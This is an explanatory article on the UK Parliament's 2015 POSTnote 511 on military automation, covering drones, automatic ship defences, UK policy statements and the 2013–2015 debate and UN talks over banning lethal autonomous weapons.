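# POSTnote 511: the UK Parliament's 2015 briefing on automation in military operations

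## What the 2015 briefing covered

POSTnote 511, "Automation in Military Operations", is a short briefing on automated military technology and the disputes around it. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) published it for members of the UK Parliament on 22 October 2015. British forces were then flying armed drones over Iraq, and states had begun discussing at the UN how to deal with weapons that would pick their own targets.

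POST is a research office inside Parliament that serves both the Commons and the Lords. Bennett (2026) writes in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* that a group of parliamentarians set it up in 1989, after members had pressed for decades for more research capacity. Its best-known product is the POSTnote, which Rathbone describes in *My placement at the parliamentary office of science and technology* as an impartial four-page briefing on a topic chosen by a board of MPs, peers and outside experts.

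Bennett, who heads the office, describes how POST works today. POST announces a project and calls for contributions. A doctoral student on a 13-week fellowship then does much of the research and drafting, supervised by a permanent member of staff. The fellow reads the literature, interviews up to 15 people from universities, companies, campaign groups and government, and finishes a draft by week eight. Two parliamentary colleagues check the draft for impartiality, and then it goes to outside reviewers, including the government department concerned. The timetable in 2015 may have differed, but POST has long used outside reviewers. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, an earlier survey of such offices, lists reviewers from government, universities, business and NGOs.

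A POSTnote makes no recommendations because members of every party have to be able to trust it. If POST came down for or against a weapons ban, readers who disagreed would have a reason to discount the facts as well. Select committees, the cross-party groups that scrutinise government, make recommendations instead, often using facts from POST. Under POST's *Editorial policy*, the authors and the head of the office still use their judgement to decide what goes into a briefing, and they do not normally revise it after publication. POSTnote 511 therefore describes the subject as it stood in October 2015.

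This account is based on the summary on POST's *Security and defence* page. According to that summary, armed forces were increasingly using automated technology to gather intelligence, navigate and deliver weapons. Remotely piloted aircraft were the most widespread example so far, but air, land and sea forces all used some automation. The note outlines current and possible future uses in combat and in "intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance", the military's term for finding out where opponents are and what they are doing. It then covers the legal, ethical and societal debate, including the question of a pre-emptive ban, a treaty that would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons systems before anyone brought them into use.

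The summary places those weapons in the future. Whether they all belonged there depends on what "autonomous" means.

### From remote control to autonomy

Remote control is at one end of the scale. A person steers the machine and operates its weapons from somewhere else, and the machine carries out each command. Automation is further along the scale. POST's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a later briefing with the same title, defines an automated system as one that performs set tasks within limits that people have fixed in advance. An autopilot that holds a given height is an example. It does the same thing under the same conditions, and its designers can list beforehand what it will do.

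POSTnote 511 defines an autonomous system as one that chooses its own course of action towards a goal and can respond to situations for which nobody programmed it. POST took this definition from the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and added that no agreed definition exists. Engineers and officials disagree about how to classify some existing machines, partly because one machine can have different levels of autonomy for different functions. A drone may fly itself home but be unable to release a bomb until a pilot presses a button, so it is more useful to consider each function separately than the aircraft as a whole.

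Lawyers often use another scale, which considers only what the person does, not how clever the machine is. *Autonomous Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict* sets out its three levels. With a human "in the loop", the weapon cannot attack until a person acts. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can attack by itself but a person can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon acts with no human input. The same article quotes the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once active, can select and engage a target without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar test, based on whether the weapon can independently select and attack targets. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, adopts the Red Cross test.

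These definitions classify real equipment differently. A simple machine that follows fixed rules may count as autonomous under the American definition, because it fires without human approval, but would be only automated under the British laboratory's definition, because it never chooses its own course of action. A ban on "autonomous weapons" could therefore cover guns that navies have carried for decades, or no weapon in service at the time, depending on which definition the treaty used.

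### The law that already applied

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. It covers new weapons even where no treaty names them. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty to which the UK is a party.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to aim only at the military ones. It also protects fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to keep fighting. Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Deaths and military advantage have no common unit, so there is no formula for weighing them, and the treaty leaves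 this to the commander's judgement at the time.

The law also requires precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, must choose means that limit civilian harm, and must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Article 36 of the same treaty requires states to check, before adopting any new weapon, whether its use would break the law.

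Automation affects each of these differently. Recognising a tank depends partly on sensors, which improve over time. Weighing the value of destroying the tank against the harm to a family sheltering behind it is a different kind of task. The duty to call off an attack assumes that someone can still notice a change. Much therefore depends on when, during an attack, a person makes the last decision.

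### Four British systems

The Reaper is an American-built propeller aircraft with a wingspan of about 20 metres. An October 2015 House of Commons Library paper, reprinted in Robotics Law Journal's *Overview of military drones used by the UK armed forces* (2016), lists five types of British military drone, from the hand-sized Black Hornet upwards. Only the Reaper could carry weapons. The RAF had ten Reapers, which it used mainly for surveillance. They had also carried out air strikes in Afghanistan and, since 2014, in Iraq.

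The flying was partly automated, but people chose the target and fired. A crew near the runway handled take-off over a direct radio link, then handed control to a second crew in Lincolnshire or Nevada, who were connected by satellite. That crew watched the video feed, often for hours, while software kept the aircraft on course. Before an attack, the crew identified the target on screen and obtained clearance under the rules of engagement, the orders that state when forces may open fire. The pilot then released the weapon, and a colleague held a laser on the target to guide it.

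The University of Birmingham's *Drones are here to stay but the government must do more*, which reports the findings of a policy commission, says that a drone differs from a manned aircraft in where the pilot is. The Ministry of Defence made the same point by replacing "unmanned" with "remotely piloted", because the older word could confuse people about the level of human control.

A Reaper is slow, has little or no defence against modern air defences, and depends on data links that an enemy can attack. An aircraft that must keep working when the link fails has to do more without its operator.

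Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun with its own radar and computer, used as a ship's last defence against incoming missiles. The radar searches the sky around the ship. When it detects an object, the computer works out the object's speed and course and compares them with criteria for a threat. If the object meets the criteria, the gun turns to track it and fires. The radar follows both the bullets and the target so that the computer can correct the aim. When the target is gone, the system searches for the next one.

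In automatic mode, the gun fires without a person approving each shot. The crew make their decisions beforehand, when they switch the system on, select the mode and set its limits, and they can stop it once it is running. It works this way because a missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three and a half seconds, too little time for someone to look at a screen, consider and press a button. The legal problem is also easier at sea, because few civilian objects fly low and at that speed towards a warship, though a crew that left the gun in automatic mode near friendly aircraft would be taking a serious risk.

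On the lawyers' scale, Phalanx has a human on the loop. *The U.S. Should Oppose the U.N.’s Attempt to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (Groves, 2015) includes it among weapons already in use that "may be considered 'autonomous'". The example supports Groves's case against a ban, because hardly anyone wanted to take such guns off ships, but it does not show that a machine could safely make the same choice in a town. POST's 2022 briefing cites an estimate that 89 countries use automatic air defences, so Britain was not unusual in having one.

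Brimstone is an air-launched missile for destroying vehicles, and it could work in two different ways. The original version has a radar seeker. Before launch, the crew choose the class of target and the area to search. The missile flies there, compares radar echoes with stored patterns of armoured vehicles, then selects a matching vehicle itself and dives on it.

The original Brimstone missile used radar to select individual targets itself. This suited the war it was designed for, against columns of tanks on a battlefield with few civilians, but it suited Afghanistan badly, where a lorry might belong to anybody. The Dual Mode version, first used in combat in 2009 according to POST, added a laser seeker. The aircrew could now choose a particular vehicle and point a laser at it, and the missile would home in on the reflection. The radar mode remained available. Of the four systems, Brimstone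 is probably the hardest to classify as either under human control or not, because the answer depends on how the crew used it.

**Taranis** was an experimental jet that BAE Systems built with the Ministry of Defence to test technology for a future combat drone. It was hard to detect on radar, first flew in 2013 and never carried live weapons. *Killer Robots*, a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, cited the jet as a sign that British firms were moving towards greater autonomy in flight and operation.

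In the mission BAE described, Taranis would fly itself to a search area along a corridor its operators had planned, look for a target there and send back what it found. People at mission command would check the target. The aircraft would make a simulated attack only if they authorised it, and would then fly itself home. The aircraft thus took over the piloting and some of the searching, but people still decided whether to fire, as they did with Reaper. Campaigners worried that little would have to change to remove that human decision too. An aircraft that can already find a target and fly an attack needs human permission because its designers and commanders require it, and they could drop that requirement, for instance when an enemy jams the link.

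### Autumn 2015

Drones were in the news that autumn because an RAF Reaper had killed two British citizens in Raqqa, Syria, on 21 August 2015, in a strike that had little to do with autonomy. The Prime Minister, David Cameron, told the Commons on 7 September that it was the first time in modern times that a British asset had carried out a strike in a country where the UK was not involved in a war. The government relied on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. In early October Cameron announced that more than 20 new aircraft would replace the ten Reapers.

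On 13 October, nine days before POST published its note, the Conservative MP Andrew Murrison raised the subject in a half-hour Commons debate (Hansard, 2015). Murrison supported both drones and the Raqqa strike, but asked whether ministers would have ordered it if a pilot's life had been at risk. A weapon that spares its user that risk may lower the bar for using force. One strike could hardly settle whether it does, and Murrison's evidence was indirect. No collaborators of the dead men seemed to have been arrested in Britain, which made the threat look less pressing than ministers had suggested. Penny Mordaunt, the armed forces minister, called the question hypothetical and referred Murrison to Cameron's statement that the government would act against a direct threat.

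Mordaunt was firmer about control, telling the House that a trained professional was in control of the system at all times. The minister said the word "drone" suggested machines free of human oversight, and dismissed that idea as science fiction. Reaper crews worked under the same rules of engagement as other aircrew, and when allies used a British aircraft, a British officer with a "red card" could veto the action.

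Parliament had already heard about weapons with no such person in control. The Labour MP Nia Griffith led a debate on "lethal autonomous robotics" in June 2013 (Hansard, 2013). In March 2015, an all-party group arranged for MPs and campaigners to meet the British delegation to the next round of UN talks, according to Article 36's *Roundtable meeting ahead of the CCW meeting on ‘lethal autonomous weapons systems’* (2015). Murrison now pointed out that Phalanx already had some independence, and asked the minister to "delineate the bounds of acceptability".

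Mordaunt added Goalkeeper, a similar ship's gun, to the example and confirmed that the export controls Murrison had listed applied to such systems. The minister also said the government had no intention of developing systems without a "human hand in the weapon command and control chain", but did not say how close to the moment of firing that hand had to be. Even a Phalanx in automatic mode has a human hand in its chain, since somebody switched it on, and so does a Brimstone searching for tanks.

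## UK policy and the case against a ban

Mordaunt's "human hand" came from a formula that the Ministry of Defence had been using since 2011. Over the next four years, ministers repeatedly told Parliament that Britain had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons, while British diplomats opposed a treaty against them. These positions are compatible because a government can change its stated intentions by making another statement, whereas a treaty would bind it, its successors and the other countries that joined. Everything the UK said about its own weapons up to October 2015 was a statement of policy or a description of practice, not a legal prohibition.

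### What the government said, 2011 to 2015

The formula appears in the Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), better known as Joint Doctrine Note 2/11. A joint doctrine note is closer to a discussion paper than to settled policy. Shields explains in *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11* that the ministry issues these notes quickly in fast-moving areas, with less rigorous checking than formal doctrine gets. The preface to the 2011 note disclaims "a position of consensus".

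The ministry distinguished automated from autonomous systems much as POST later did, but it defined autonomy more strictly. It said an autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and does not depend on human oversight, though people may still oversee it. The system's overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

The ministry then narrowed its definition of autonomy much further. Autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and would need a human level of situational understanding. No unmanned aircraft in service or development met this standard. A machine running very complex rules would still count as automated, provided someone could show that it was following them. Under this definition, a drone could find, choose and attack a target without anyone's approval and still not be autonomous. The ministry did not apply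 the definition consistently, since elsewhere in the note it called C-RAM, a land-based relative of Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, an autonomous weapon.

The ministry wrote that it "currently has no intention" of developing systems that operate without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain, but that it wanted more automation where this would make systems more effective. It said that an aircraft that searches an area and reports targets to a supervisor would need only "a small technical step" to fire on its own, and that this would be "entirely legal" if the aircraft's software properly assessed the rules of armed conflict and the rules of engagement.

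The Ministry of Defence thought that meeting the requirements of distinction and proportionality would probably require artificial intelligence, which most estimates then put between five and fifteen years away. Some autonomous operation was probably already achievable where targets were easy to recognise and the surroundings uncluttered, and the ministry mentioned Brimstone as a source of relevant data.

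Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, answered questions about the policy in the House of Lords on 26 March 2013. Hansard's *Armed Forces* (2013) records that Lord Harris of Haringey asked about Mantis, a BAE Systems drone that the company advertised as "able to think for itself". Astor said the ministry had helped to fund trials of Mantis but was no longer involved, and that it "currently" had no intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention. Lord West of Spithead, a former head of the Royal Navy, by contrast saw considerable merit in autonomous defences against missiles and torpedoes, and asked whether Britain had stopped developing them.

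Astor answered with a comparison to an automatic gearbox, which reacts to a few inputs in the same way every time. A fully autonomous system would use artificial intelligence to make high-level decisions, and nobody could fully predict the results in detail. The operation of weapons, Astor added, "will always—always—be under human control". This was a much stronger promise than the one in the doctrine note because it wasn't qualified by "currently", but it was still only a minister's promise. Astor had also just said that the human role in the navy's automatic defences was to set the parameters, so "control" could mean something a person did before the weapons fired.

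That May, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to declare national moratoriums on what he called lethal autonomous robotics. The UK told the UN Human Rights Council that existing rules were sufficient and that it did not support a ban. Article 36's *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots* (2013) described Britain as isolated. Griffith's Commons debate on 17 June was largely about this refusal. The reply by Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, is the fullest account of the policy before 2015.

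According to Hansard (2013), Burt accepted Griffith's definition, which was essentially the American one. He said the UK did not possess such weapons and had "no intention of developing them", and that the ministry's science programme did not fund research into them. Paul Flynn, a Labour MP, then asked how they differed from a naval weapon that worked entirely automatically once somebody had set it up. Burt, who had asked officials about this, replied that setting the parameters was the human element. But Griffith's definition makes no exception for weapons whose parameters a person has set, so Burt was applying a narrower definition than the one he had accepted.

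Burt also refused to turn the policy into a moratorium. He said that nobody could know how the technology would develop, and that it would be wrong to deny the armed forces "legitimate and effective capabilities". The government therefore reserved the right to develop and use new technology within the law, which meant that its stated policy could change. A letter from Burt later that month also kept the option open, according to Article 36's *Letter from UK Government reiterates position on killer robots*.

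West asked again in November 2014, this time in writing. Astor answered that in British operations a human assessed every target and authorised every release of weapons. Humans also acquired all the targets, except with a few defensive systems such as Phalanx, and even there "a human is required to authorise weapons release". Article 36's *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control* reprints the answer.

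Astor's answer described practice, and it is hard to reconcile with a gun that fires in automatic mode without anyone approving the shot. The two are consistent only if switching the gun to automatic counts as authorising whatever it fires at next. Before the next UN talks, Article 36 asked the government whether, once a commander has authorised an attack on a group of military vehicles, the weapon may decide which of them to hit. Brimstone did roughly that in its radar mode. Astor's answer could still have been accurate if crews were not using that mode on operations at the time, but it did not settle what the policy allowed.

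The talks took place in Geneva from 13 to 17 April 2015, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2015) compiled a record of the talks from published statements and campaigners' notes for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a ban. The British delegation said lethal autonomous weapons systems "do not exist and may never exist". It gave a non-exhaustive list of ten questions that targeting staff work through repeatedly before an attack. The delegation said a robot able to answer them would need programming beyond current technology and even beyond what anyone envisaged for the future, because the process relied on human judgement.

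In the legal session the delegation said it had "no reason to believe" that humanitarian law could not deal with an evolution in automation. *UK government backs international development of 'killer robots' at UN* (Hooton, 2015) quotes a Foreign Office spokesperson, who told the Guardian more bluntly that the government did not see the need for a prohibition. The headline overstates the government's position, since the spokesperson also said that Britain was not developing such weapons and was concentrating on remotely piloted systems "rather than highly automated systems". This focus seems at odds with the doctrine note, in which the ministry had wanted more automation.

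### The argument from existing law

The government never set its case out formally, but its statements add up to an argument with three premises:

1. Humanitarian law already forbids any weapon that cannot comply with it.
2. States have to review new weapons before adopting them, and these reviews keep unlawful ones out of service.
3. Nobody has agreed what an autonomous weapon is, so a ban could catch useful and lawful systems.

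If all three hold, a ban adds nothing where a weapon is unlawful and does damage where it is lawful.

Burt gave two versions of the first premise in one speech. Griffith had said that robots might never be able to meet the requirements of humanitarian law. Burt replied that "they will not", and that existing law should therefore prevent the development of such robots. He also said that the Geneva Conventions were robust enough "to regulate the development and use of these weapon systems". Article 36 pointed out that the two statements are consistent only if "regulate" means "prohibit".

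If the government meant that the law already rules these weapons out, Britain could have signed a ban and given up little, since the treaty would only have written down what ministers believed the law to be. If it meant that the law merely regulates them, some could be lawful, and a ban would take away a real option. The second reading fits better with the doctrine note and with Burt's reserving of rights. It also makes the case against a treaty more coherent, but it is less reassuring, because the law would then prohibit fewer of these weapons as machines got better at telling fighters from civilians and at weighing civilian harm.

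Other states did not necessarily interpret the law as Burt did. Ray Mabus, the US Navy Secretary, said in 2015 that the navy should move towards an autonomous strike fighter. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an essay in the RAF's journal from late that year, Beldon took this and similar remarks as a sign that the United States was planning for weapons that the UK thought unlawful. Existing law can hardly serve as a ban if a close ally thinks it permits these weapons.

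The second premise concerns weapons reviews, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. In Britain, a legal team at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the part of the Ministry of Defence that also produced the doctrine note, carried them out. The ministry distinguished weapons law, which governs whether a weapon and its general uses are lawful, from targeting law, which governs whether a particular attack with it is lawful. A review before the weapon enters service can cover only the first.

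C-RAM and Phalanx had both passed review. The ministry said that humans had too little time to respond, and it thought the damage C-RAM could prevent justified the risk to bystanders from its automatic mode. A weapon that searched for targets over a town for hours would be much harder to approve. The ministry expected weapons to become less predictable as missions and surroundings became more complex, so test results would be least useful to reviewers for the weapons that worried people most. It thought someone would have to supervise such missions throughout over a two-way data link, and that the weapon would have to log its decisions for any later inquiry.

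Each government also reviews its own weapons. At Geneva, as Wareham records, Kathleen Lawand of the International Committee of the Red Cross encouraged every state to carry out reviews but warned that states might apply the law inconsistently. India's delegation asked when a weapon that improves by small steps becomes new enough to need a review. The UK partly addressed the problem of inconsistency by proposing that states be more open about how they develop and review these systems. This would have let outsiders compare standards, but it would not have stopped states whose standards were low.

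Before 2015, the government explained the third premise least. Burt's remark about legitimate capabilities comes closest, and Amnesty International UK quotes a later, plainer statement that a ban would "prejudice legitimate technological advances". The worry was fair, because the definition Burt accepted does seem to cover Phalanx. But Burt readily said which weapons Britain would not build, so the government must have had some idea of how to distinguish them from legitimate ones. The best reply is probably that a policy can use a vaguer definition than a treaty can, because a minister interprets the government's own promise, whereas other states would have a say in whether Britain was keeping to a treaty.

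### The case that machines could spare civilians

Ministers argued that a ban was unnecessary, while some British officers argued that it might lead to more civilian deaths. The basis of the officers' argument appears in the ministry's doctrine note, which reasons that a robot cannot hate or be driven by anger to a massacre like the one American troops carried out at My Lai in 1968, so "in theory" autonomy "should enable more ethical and legal warfare". The ministry also gave a counterargument, that to a robot, a school bus and a tank are both just algorithms in a program.

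Wing Commander Guy Edwards, who worked at the doctrine centre, developed the case in a personal paper, *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*, dated September 2013. It starts with how badly people behave. In a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office, 17% of the soldiers and marines questioned thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Only 40% of the marines and 55% of the soldiers would have reported a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. More than 80% had received training on how to treat non-combatants.

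Edwards's main argument is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A guard who suspects that an approaching stranger is a suicide bomber may die by waiting to be sure. A robot can wait, and if it guesses wrong, the army loses a machine, which most people would prefer to a civilian's death. Robots could also carry recorders, and might discourage crimes by the soldiers working beside them.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed restraining such a machine with an "ethical governor", software that sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. It checks each proposed attack against coded versions of the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks any that break them. A rule against firing near a listed hospital is fairly easy to code, but proportionality is harder. Edwards concedes that it would be difficult to assess with algorithms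 alone, but hopes that lawyers and programmers could together produce criteria stricter than those commanders now apply.

Both officers departed from their ministers' position, but on different points. Edwards saw no legal case for a ban but thought the existing treaties looked inadequate. States had agreed Additional Protocol I in 1977, the year the first home computers came out, and Edwards wanted extra regulation "as a matter of urgency". This view conflicts with the government's first premise. Wing Commander Jim Beldon thought existing law was a suitable basis for a humanitarian code for these weapons, but doubted that Astor's promise that humans would "always" be in control was sustainable, or even desirable. Beldon argued that if machines ever came to judge better than people, states should let them make lethal decisions.

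Beldon admits that Arkin's case rests mostly on evidence that soldiers behave badly, which does not show that robots would behave well. The comparison with a frightened soldier also favours robots, because a Reaper crew is already out of danger and can watch a target for hours before deciding. Much of what Edwards wanted from robots was therefore available with a person still making the decision. Autonomy adds speed and the ability to continue when the communications link fails. The ethical governor does not require an autonomous weapon either, since software that could recognise an unlawful attack could also block one that a human had ordered.

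## The case for a ban and the first UN talks

Campaigners for a ban doubted that software such as Arkin's governor could apply the law of war, and many thought a machine should not choose whom to kill even if it could apply that law. The British group Article 36 called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012. That November, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report containing most of the arguments campaigners later used. In April 2013 these and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a treaty against developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons.

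Human Rights Watch defined those weapons much more widely than the Ministry of Defence did. Its definition covered any robot that selects and attacks targets with no human input, or with too little supervision to make a difference. At the launch, campaigners said the ban had to be pre-emptive because investment and new military doctrine would soon make the weapons impossible to stop (Human Rights Watch, 2013).

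### Law and responsibility

The legal argument begins with distinction, the duty to tell civilians from combatants. Fighters in many wars wear no uniform, so a soldier has to work out what people are doing and why. *Losing Humanity* gives the example of a mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier may recognise a frightened parent, but a robot may register only one person running towards it and two people with guns.

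Better sensors and software might fix that, but they would not answer an objection from Article 36. The ministry had written that distinction and proportionality would be "difficult for a machine to solve". The group replied that these rules are not problems to be solved, because they require a person to make a moral judgement. The rules get their force from people who choose to obey them when they could do otherwise, and a machine that cannot choose to break the law does not make that choice.

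The best reply is that the law applies to the people who plan an attack, and they can make the judgement before they launch the weapon. The Australian Army article *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control* gives the examples of a battle in empty desert and a hunt for submarines, where a commander can be fairly sure that no civilians are present. The weapon then never has to weigh civilian harm, provided that the commander's assumptions hold until it has finished. This defeats the claim that every autonomous weapon must be unlawful, but the argument is much weaker for a weapon that searches a town for a day, and existing law sets no numerical limit on the duration or area of a search.

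Campaigners also asked who would be responsible for a massacre that nobody had ordered. A war crime normally requires that somebody meant to do wrong or knowingly took the risk. The commander may not have foreseen what the weapon would do, and the programmer may have written the code years earlier for a different war. The manufacturer sold a lawful product, and punishing the robot would be pointless. *Losing Humanity* considers holding each of the four responsible and finds no satisfactory option.

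Governments disagreed about this too, according to *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW* (Boulanin, 2016), a survey for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. France and Germany thought there might be a gap in individual criminal responsibility. Sweden and Ireland answered that a state is always responsible for the weapons it uses. State responsibility might get victims compensation, but it would not put anyone on trial. A state could go further and make it a crime to launch a weapon without knowing roughly what it will do. A careful commander whose weapon failed unforeseeably would still go unpunished, as soldiers who make honest mistakes do now. The gap is real, though probably narrower than campaigners suggested.

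### Killing by machine and the threshold for war

The moral objection would apply even if robots made fewer mistakes than people. Chile said at the UN talks in 2015 that a machine must not decide who lives and who dies. The reasoning is that someone who understands the value of life should at least consider a person before that person is killed, whereas a machine only matches sensor readings to a pattern.

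Campaigners linked this to the Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of war. Under the clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still apply where no treaty covers a case. But public conscience is hard to measure, and governments could disagree about what it required.

Canada's delegation answered with a question about "the dignity of those whose lives could be saved". The Czech Republic and Israel argued that using such weapons might sometimes be a moral duty if they spared more civilians. Anyone who judges a weapon by how many civilians it kills will find this argument hard to reject, but people who think certain ways of killing are wrong regardless of the numbers can reject it. Trials of the weapon could not settle that disagreement.

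Campaigners also feared that leaders would go to war more readily if they had no soldiers to lose. Austria and Germany shared the worry, and Pakistan told the 2015 meeting that these weapons would encourage war. But Murrison had raised the same point about the Reaper, and it applies to cruise missiles as well, so it is not a reason to ban autonomy in particular.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics in the Campaign, made a narrower version of this argument that fits autonomous weapons better. Two sides' systems could react to each other in ways neither had planned, and fighting could spread before anyone could stop it. Accurate targeting would not remove this danger. The obvious response is to keep people in charge of starting an attack, which is close to what the campaigners wanted.

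### Meaningful human control

In *Killer Robots*, its April 2013 paper on British policy, Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control" as the standard. The group welcomed Lord Astor's promise that weapons would always be under human control but thought it meant very little, because somebody always sets a weapon's parameters, so every weapon is under human control in that sense. Two months later, Burt told the Commons that automatic naval weapons were under human control because people set their parameters.

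Article 36 set three minimum requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting each object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects.
- **Action.** A person has to do something positive to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

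These requirements apply to each attack because an operator's information goes out of date. One attack may include several objects, such as the vehicles in a convoy. If the weapon moves to another location, someone has to check for places such as schools or clinics there, because approval for the first attack does not cover it. Under this standard, a crew might lawfully send a missile against tanks in one valley for a few minutes, but not let it patrol a province.

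Article 36 accepted that people already defended ships' automatic guns on similar grounds, because the crew limits where and for how long they operate. But it complained that the ministry had never said how tight those limits had to be. It asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks and to explain what that involved. It also asked the government to strengthen its promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons, to accept that an international treaty was needed, and to tell British arms companies that such weapons were incompatible with UK policy.

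The government came fairly close to accepting the idea in private. Article 36's *Roundtable on UK position on autonomous weapons systems* (2015) reports that everyone at the parliamentary meeting in March 2015 broadly agreed that meaningful human control was necessary and that it included deliberate action by an operator who knew the law and the context. The British delegation asked for a definition, but others thought it would be more useful for states to endorse the principle first.

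That order suited campaigners, because the vagueness of "meaningful" helped them gather support. At the UN talks the next month, France called the phrase "too vague", and the United States preferred its own "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is only slightly more exact, if at all. Some lawyers thought the idea added nothing, because existing law already requires commanders to exercise control. Others saw it as a new principle alongside distinction and proportionality.

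Goose, in *Statement to Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Side Event*, argued for Human Rights Watch that requiring human control amounts to banning fully autonomous weapons, with the same rule stated as a duty instead of a prohibition. The two overlap, but a ban covers weapons by type, while a control rule covers how people use them. Brimstone missiles could therefore meet the control requirement in one attack and fail it in the next. A control rule avoids much of the argument over definitions, but it is harder to police because inspectors can't observe how carefully an operator thought about an attack, whereas they can count missiles.

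### The open letter of July 2015

At a conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban. The idea came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). Russell had spoken at the UN talks that April. Toby Walsh, an Australian researcher who presented the letter with Russell, told Communications of the ACM (2015) that it was meant to "help move the UN talks along".

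Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 researchers in the field and 11,000 other people among the signatories at the launch. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) printed the text with a later count of 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others. The signatories included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. The letter now has 34,378 signatures on the website of the Future of Life Institute, the charity that organised it (*Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, 2015).

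The signatories defined autonomous weapons much as the US Department of Defense did, and gave the example of an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who meet set criteria. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because people choose the targets for those. They wrote that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". The British delegation had said in April that lethal autonomous weapons systems might never exist, but it meant robots that could work through a targeting officer's questions, which are far more complex than a quadcopter that matches people to a description.

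The signatories' main argument was that if one major military power pushed ahead with these weapons, others would almost certainly follow, leading to an arms race. Unlike nuclear weapons, these weapons would not need rare and expensive materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply. The weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and sooner or later terrorists, dictators and warlords would buy them on the black market and use them for assassinations or to kill members of one ethnic group.

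This is a good answer to Edwards and Arkin, who had compared a robot with a soldier in an army that tries to obey the law. A weapon could make the RAF more careful and still be a disaster once others had copied it. The argument's weakness is that cheap, easily copied weapons are also hard to ban, and warlords would ignore a treaty. The signatories cited the ban on chemical weapons, which most chemists supported. But inspectors can look for chemicals, while a software update may be enough to make a remotely piloted quadcopter autonomous. Russell had told the UN meeting that experts could examine a weapon's hardware or software to see whether it allowed meaningful human control. Governments would have to allow these inspections, and Russia doubted that states would share even general information about their programmes. A ban would probably do more to stop arms companies from mass-producing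 the weapons than to keep them from a determined group.

The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" seems to exclude defensive guns like Phalanx from the ban, which removes one of the usual objections to a treaty. But states could then argue about which weapons are defensive.

### How the subject reached Geneva

Heyns's 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council made the campaigners' demand a diplomatic issue. Campaign groups then pressed the members of the CCW to take it up, and in November 2013 its 117 states parties agreed to hold a meeting of experts, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. The CCW lets its members add protocols on particular kinds of weapon. In 1995, after only about two years of talks, they added one banning blinding lasers before any army had used them. Campaigners wanted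 a similar protocol for autonomous weapons, but the experts were only mandated to "discuss" them.

Delegations from 87 countries met from 13 to 16 May 2014, with the French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel in the chair. They heard from engineers, lawyers, philosophers and soldiers, including Arkin, and spent much of the time discussing how to define the weapons. France and the United States thought it was too early to define weapons that did not yet exist. China thought the talks would not reach a meaningful conclusion without a definition. VCDNP (2018), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, later recorded that the delegations also disagreed on whether existing law made the weapons illegal.

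Wareham lists Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan as calling for a ban. Austria proposed a temporary halt to testing and development. Boulanin and Grip, in *Humanitarian arms control*, report that Spain wanted to settle first what the halt would cover, while France objected that it would hold back civilian research using the same technology. Human control was the easiest point to agree on, and Simon-Michel reported that many delegations found the idea useful. In November the states parties agreed to meet again, although Russia doubted that continuing was wise.

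Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the second meeting, in April 2015. Wareham counted 90 countries there, while *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (Morley, 2015) gives 88. Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined the supporters of a ban, and Croatia, Ireland and Sri Lanka wanted to keep the option of a ban open. Germany ruled out acquiring weapons that would make life-and-death decisions with no possibility of human intervention. Canada, France, Japan and the UK said they had no plans to acquire fully autonomous weapons, but none of them supported a ban. Only Israel and the United States explicitly kept open the option of acquiring such weapons.

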